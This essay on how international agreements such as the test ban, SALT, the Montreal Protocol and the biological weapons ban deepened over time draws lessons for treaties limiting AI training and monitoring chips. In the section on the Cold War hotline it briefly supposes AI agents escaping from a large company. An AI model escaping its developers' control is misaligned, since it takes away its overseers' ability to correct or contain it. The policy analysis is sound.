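### Promises that are easy to keep

Governments keep most of the international agreements they sign, usually without anyone threatening to punish them. Some scholars, known as the managerial school, conclude that openness, technical help and consultation matter much more than enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that governments mostly sign agreements that require little of them. They imagine school orchestras that make no more mistakes after a cut in rehearsals,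 perhaps because they have switched to easier music.

Downs and colleagues define the depth of an agreement as how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done anyway. In general, a deeper agreement makes cheating more tempting and therefore needs a stronger punishment. Suppose that a country gains G by cheating, and that its partners then withdraw benefits worth L a year for T years. If a benefit next year is worth d times as much as the same benefit now, cheating does not pay when

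G ≤ L × (d + d² + … + dᵀ).

If d is 0.95 and the punishment lasts forever, the sum in brackets is 19. Punishment of this kind cannot deter a country that would gain more from breaking the agreement than 19 times what it would lose in a year of being punished. In Downs and colleagues' example of a trade agreement, two periods of punishment are enough to enforce a 5% cut in tariffs, but even permanent punishment cannot enforce a cut of more than about 37%.

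Earlier agreements broadly suggest that more ambitious commitments need stronger enforcement. Under the ambitious Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, both the United States and Japan built ships that exceeded its limits or their announced size. Mediterranean countries agreed on a pollution plan by removing every meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution increased. When countries agreed on much freer trade in the 1990s, they also made it easier to punish violations.

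Even if governments complied perfectly with an AI incident channel, that would be weak evidence that they would keep to a limit on training, because they give up little by using a channel but might have to give up a military or economic advantage under a training limit.

### From the hotline to START

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments agreed to set up a hotline on 20 June 1963. 46 days later, on 5 August, they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The hotline did not open until 30 August, so it cannot have helped to negotiate the treaty. The missile crisis helped bring about both agreements, and it contributed much more to the treaty than the hotline agreement did.

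Earlier negotiations did help. Talks on a test ban had begun in October 1958 but stalled over inspections, which the United States wanted because underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes. In August 1962 the United States and Britain offered an alternative draft that did not ban underground tests. When the Soviet Union accepted this approach in July 1963, negotiators finished the text in less than two weeks.

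The partial ban seems to have taken pressure off governments to agree a complete one. Radioactive fallout had alarmed the public, and the protest movement shrank once the three countries moved their tests underground. To win votes in the Senate, President Kennedy had promised to continue underground testing vigorously, and the United States carried out more than half of its nuclear tests after signing the treaty. Countries did not sign a complete ban until 1996, 33 years later, and it has still not entered into force. The partial ban was probably worth having anyway, because it greatly reduced fallout and a complete ban was not available in 1963.

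The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in November 1969, had other causes. The Soviet Union had nearly caught up in long-range missiles, both countries faced the cost of missile defences, and satellites now let each count the other's launchers. The first agreements, in May 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers and restricted missile defences. SALT II followed in June 1979, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December and the US Senate never approved the treaty.

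Downs and colleagues consider both SALT agreements shallow. The first, a 1972 freeze, let each country add missiles on submarines and improve the missiles it already had. SALT II would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%, and its limits closely matched what the two countries already planned to build. The START treaty of July 1991 was deeper, cutting missiles and bombers by about 30% and warheads by about 40%.

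SALT made START easier to write and check, since the United States and the Soviet Union had already worked out how to count missiles, promised not to interfere with each other's satellites, and set up a commission to discuss suspected violations. But SALT did not lead the Soviet Union to accept inspectors on its territory. Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to inspections, first of military exercises in a confidence-building agreement in September 1986, then under a treaty on medium-range missiles 15 months later. The exercise inspections may have given both armies useful practice, but Gorbachev's change of policy explains most of the progress, including START, which came 28 years after the hotline agreement. Downs and colleagues add that even START is an uncertain example of deep cooperation because the Soviet system was collapsing.

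### The ozone layer

The ozone agreements are much better evidence for starting small. In March 1985, countries signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them only to research and cooperation. They had failed to agree on cuts in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then used in refrigerators and spray cans, so they arranged further talks, aiming to finish in 1987. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987 and required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In June 1990 its members decided to end that use by 2000, and in November 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

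Scientific evidence and industry support were major causes of this tightening. American producers began to support an international limit in 1986, partly because they feared that Congress would otherwise restrict only them. In March 1988, a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was thinning well beyond Antarctica and that CFCs were largely to blame. DuPont, the largest producer, announced within days that it would stop making them. It expected to sell substitutes, and CFCs were a small part of its business.

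The agreement's design also helped. Bodansky and Diringer point to a procedure that lets members tighten controls as evidence changes. Stricter limits on chemicals already covered don't need ratification, and if members cannot reach consensus, a large enough majority can bind everyone to them. The limits agreed in June 1990 took effect this way after about eight months, while other changes agreed at the same meeting, such as controls on new chemicals, needed ratification and took 25 months. This case passes Pahle and colleagues' test well, because the 1987 agreement had removed an obstacle that would have delayed the next step.

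Downs and colleagues are more skeptical, citing two 1994 studies that found the protocol achieved little beyond what countries and companies would have done anyway. This may well be true of the 1987 limits, but a shallow agreement can still be a good beginning if it can be deepened quickly. The studies were also too early to assess the later phase-out in developing countries, which a fund set up in 1990 helped to pay for.

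### A ban without inspectors

In 1968 Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons, because a ban that also covered chemical weapons would be harder to agree on. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969. Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

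The same ban required much more change from some countries than from others. The United States had already given up its weapons, so it had little left to do. The Soviet Union would have had to abandon an active programme, but secretly expanded it instead. From about 1973 it built up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A scientist who defected in 1989 revealed the scale of the programme, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, twenty years after the convention was signed.

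Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have still not added inspections to it. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information every year, but many countries have not taken part. From 1995 they negotiated an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would put the secrets of biotechnology companies and defence laboratories at risk. AI companies would probably make the same argument against inspecting them.

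The 1972 ban on biological weapons did not prevent a stronger ban on chemical ones. It committed its members to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, and in January 1993 countries signed a ban with inspections. But that took almost 21 years, and the use of poison gas in the Iran–Iraq war and the end of the Cold War probably contributed more than the promise to negotiate. The lesson for AI is to be very wary of a binding limit whose inspections will come later. If some governments secretly broke the limit, those that kept it would be at a disadvantage, perhaps for decades, without knowing it.

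### Inspections that became stronger

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. Unlike the biological convention, it had inspections from the start, carried out by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Finke attributes this unprecedented degree of international control to a strong belief that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk.

After Iraq's defeat in 1991, inspectors uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme that their routine checks of declared sites had missed. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency confirmed in 1992 that the agency could demand inspections of undeclared sites, but North Korea refused one the next year. In May 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a standard agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. This was about six years after the discovery in Iraq and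 almost 29 years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. Each country must accept the protocol separately, but more than 140 have.

Comparing Iraq with Sverdlovsk is the best argument for setting up an inspectorate early. Each case revealed serious weaknesses in an agreement. The nuclear agency had trained staff, a legal basis and years of records, so it could work out what it had missed and propose a remedy. The Biological Weapons Convention had no organisation to do this. The comparison is imperfect because Iraq had lost a war and had to admit inspectors, whereas the Soviet Union was a superpower. The agency's routine checks had also previously given other countries false assurance about Iraq.

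### Few countries or many

An early agreement could include only the countries most willing to accept strict rules, or it could invite everyone. In a model that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom published in 1998, members vote on a single policy. In a simplified version, eleven countries could join, and members decide by majority vote how much pollution to allow. If all eleven join, they choose the level preferred by the sixth-strictest country. If only the five strictest join, they choose the level preferred by the third-strictest. The smaller group gets a stricter agreement, but the other six countries can carry on polluting.

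Gilligan (2004) points out in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that the result depends on all members having the same limit. In Gilligan's model, countries bargain over separate limits, so adding a reluctant country does not weaken the others' commitments. The Montreal Protocol allowed countries different levels of CFCs. It took effect with 29 countries and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of world consumption.

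Other research gives some support to each view. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that larger groups of countries reach shallower first agreements on trade, but that this is not true of follow-up agreements. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) argue in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* that a choice between depth and participation is too simple a description, because agreements can be deep in several ways.

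A training limit is closer to the 1998 model. A model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP is about as dangerous in one country as in another, so a reluctant member would press for a higher limit for everyone. Reporting and chip counting are closer to Gilligan's model. Malaysia could record the chips in its data centres while the United States also reported training runs, and neither would have to relax its rules to suit the other. Many countries could therefore join a reporting agreement early while the United States and China negotiated a training limit.

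### What carries over to AI

AI resembles the ozone case in that a few private companies make the product, and some of them prefer common rules to rules that bind only them. But DuPont expected to sell a replacement for CFCs, while AI companies have no substitute for stronger models that would earn them as much. Customers also get much more value from AI than they got from CFCs, since other chemicals could cool a refrigerator. Companies may therefore accept common audits or even limits on the pace of development, but the ozone case gives little reason to expect them to accept a long halt.

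Governments could try to create other supporters. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* explains that early climate policy faces strong established industries and has no comparable group to defend it. AI restriction is in much the same position. Public contracts for chip monitors, secure data centres and model tests would create companies and professions that gain from stricter rules. These groups could later become a problem, as Germany's renewable energy companies did. For example, auditors paid to inspect new models would have a reason to oppose a halt to new models.

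Oil tanker rules are a useful precedent for regulating equipment rather than behaviour. From 1954 to 1978, countries tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, with little success. They then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Inspectors could check these in port and detain a ship without the right certificate, at a cost to its owner of about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive. Rules about where chips are and how they are connected should likewise be easier to enforce than rules about what a model may do, at least at sites that inspectors can enter.

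The warning signs for AI are harder to interpret than those for ozone. Scientists in different countries could measure ozone and compare their results, but researchers still disagree about what a test of an AI model shows. After an AI accident, as after Sverdlovsk, one government might suspect something serious while another offers an innocent explanation that nobody can disprove.

The Cold War hotline is also an imperfect model. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, notes that a handful of states hold nuclear weapons, in known places and under a chain of command. Most AI risk does not fit this description. Two governments with a good communication channel could help contain AI agents that escaped from a large company, but they might be unable to identify someone misusing a downloaded model.

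Changes in technology could strengthen or weaken an AI agreement. Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined. Cheap chip monitors could likewise make cooperation on AI easier. But Downs and colleagues also thought that the falling relative cost of nuclear weapons was weakening the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and better algorithms are reducing the cost of powerful models much faster.

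Punishment may also work less well for AI. The earlier formula assumes that a cheating country will still be vulnerable to its partners next year. Suppose instead that the country's AI lead has a 50% chance each year of putting it beyond punishment. Then d falls from 0.95 to 0.475, and the sum in brackets falls from 19 to 0.9, even if the partners would keep up the punishment forever. The partners would have to detect the project early and stop it, because a threat to withdraw benefits later would deter very little.

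### Historical intervals and the pace of AI

The biggest difference from the earlier cases is how fast AI is improving. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, based largely on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The best public models have reached about 27 hours. The table shows how many doublings would fit into the historical intervals at this rate.

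| From | To | Interval | Doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Partial Test Ban, August 1963 | 9 months | 2.5 |
| Vienna Convention, March 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 30 months | 8 |
| Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | Decision to end CFC use, June 1990 | 33 months | 9 |
| Discovery of Iraq's programme, 1991 | Additional Protocol, May 1997 | 6 years | 20 |
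| First SALT agreements, May 1972 | START, July 1991 | 19 years | 64 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, April 1972 | Inspections | Over 54 years, still none | – |

Nobody knows how long the trend will last, so the larger numbers are not forecasts. But AI capabilities could change a lot even over the shorter intervals. Over nine months, a time horizon of 27 hours would grow to about 150 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. Over 30 months, it would grow to more than 8,000 hours, about four years of work.

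The doubling time seems to be a fairly reliable measure of progress on tests. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. AI may be improving more slowly at real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in messy real work than the charts imply, and that the gap is growing. If the true doubling time were twice as long, time horizons would still grow about 18-fold in 30 months.

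Progress inside the companies may matter more. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR investigated the company for 11 weeks and found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although people still directed the research. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Even the Montreal Protocol's quick procedure for putting new limits into effect took twice as long as that. If governments signed an AI version of the Vienna Convention today and then moved as fast as they did on ozone, they would agree on their first limits in mid-2029, more than a year after OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher.

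Governments may not need as long between agreements as they took in the past. Much of that time passed while they waited for a shock, a new leader or better evidence, and they sometimes moved quickly afterwards. The Partial Test Ban Treaty took only nine months from the Cuban missile crisis because a draft already existed. It also avoided the hardest problem, inspection, which a serious limit on AI would have to address.

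The staged plan by Scher and colleagues resembles the gradual path of most earlier agreements. At the current pace of AI progress, governments would have to work on several of its stages at once. A first agreement should at least set a date for negotiating limits, as countries did in Vienna. It could also create a permanent technical staff and let members tighten reporting thresholds without another round of ratification. An incident channel with none of these features would still be useful in an emergency, but governments would have to negotiate almost everything else after the next shock.
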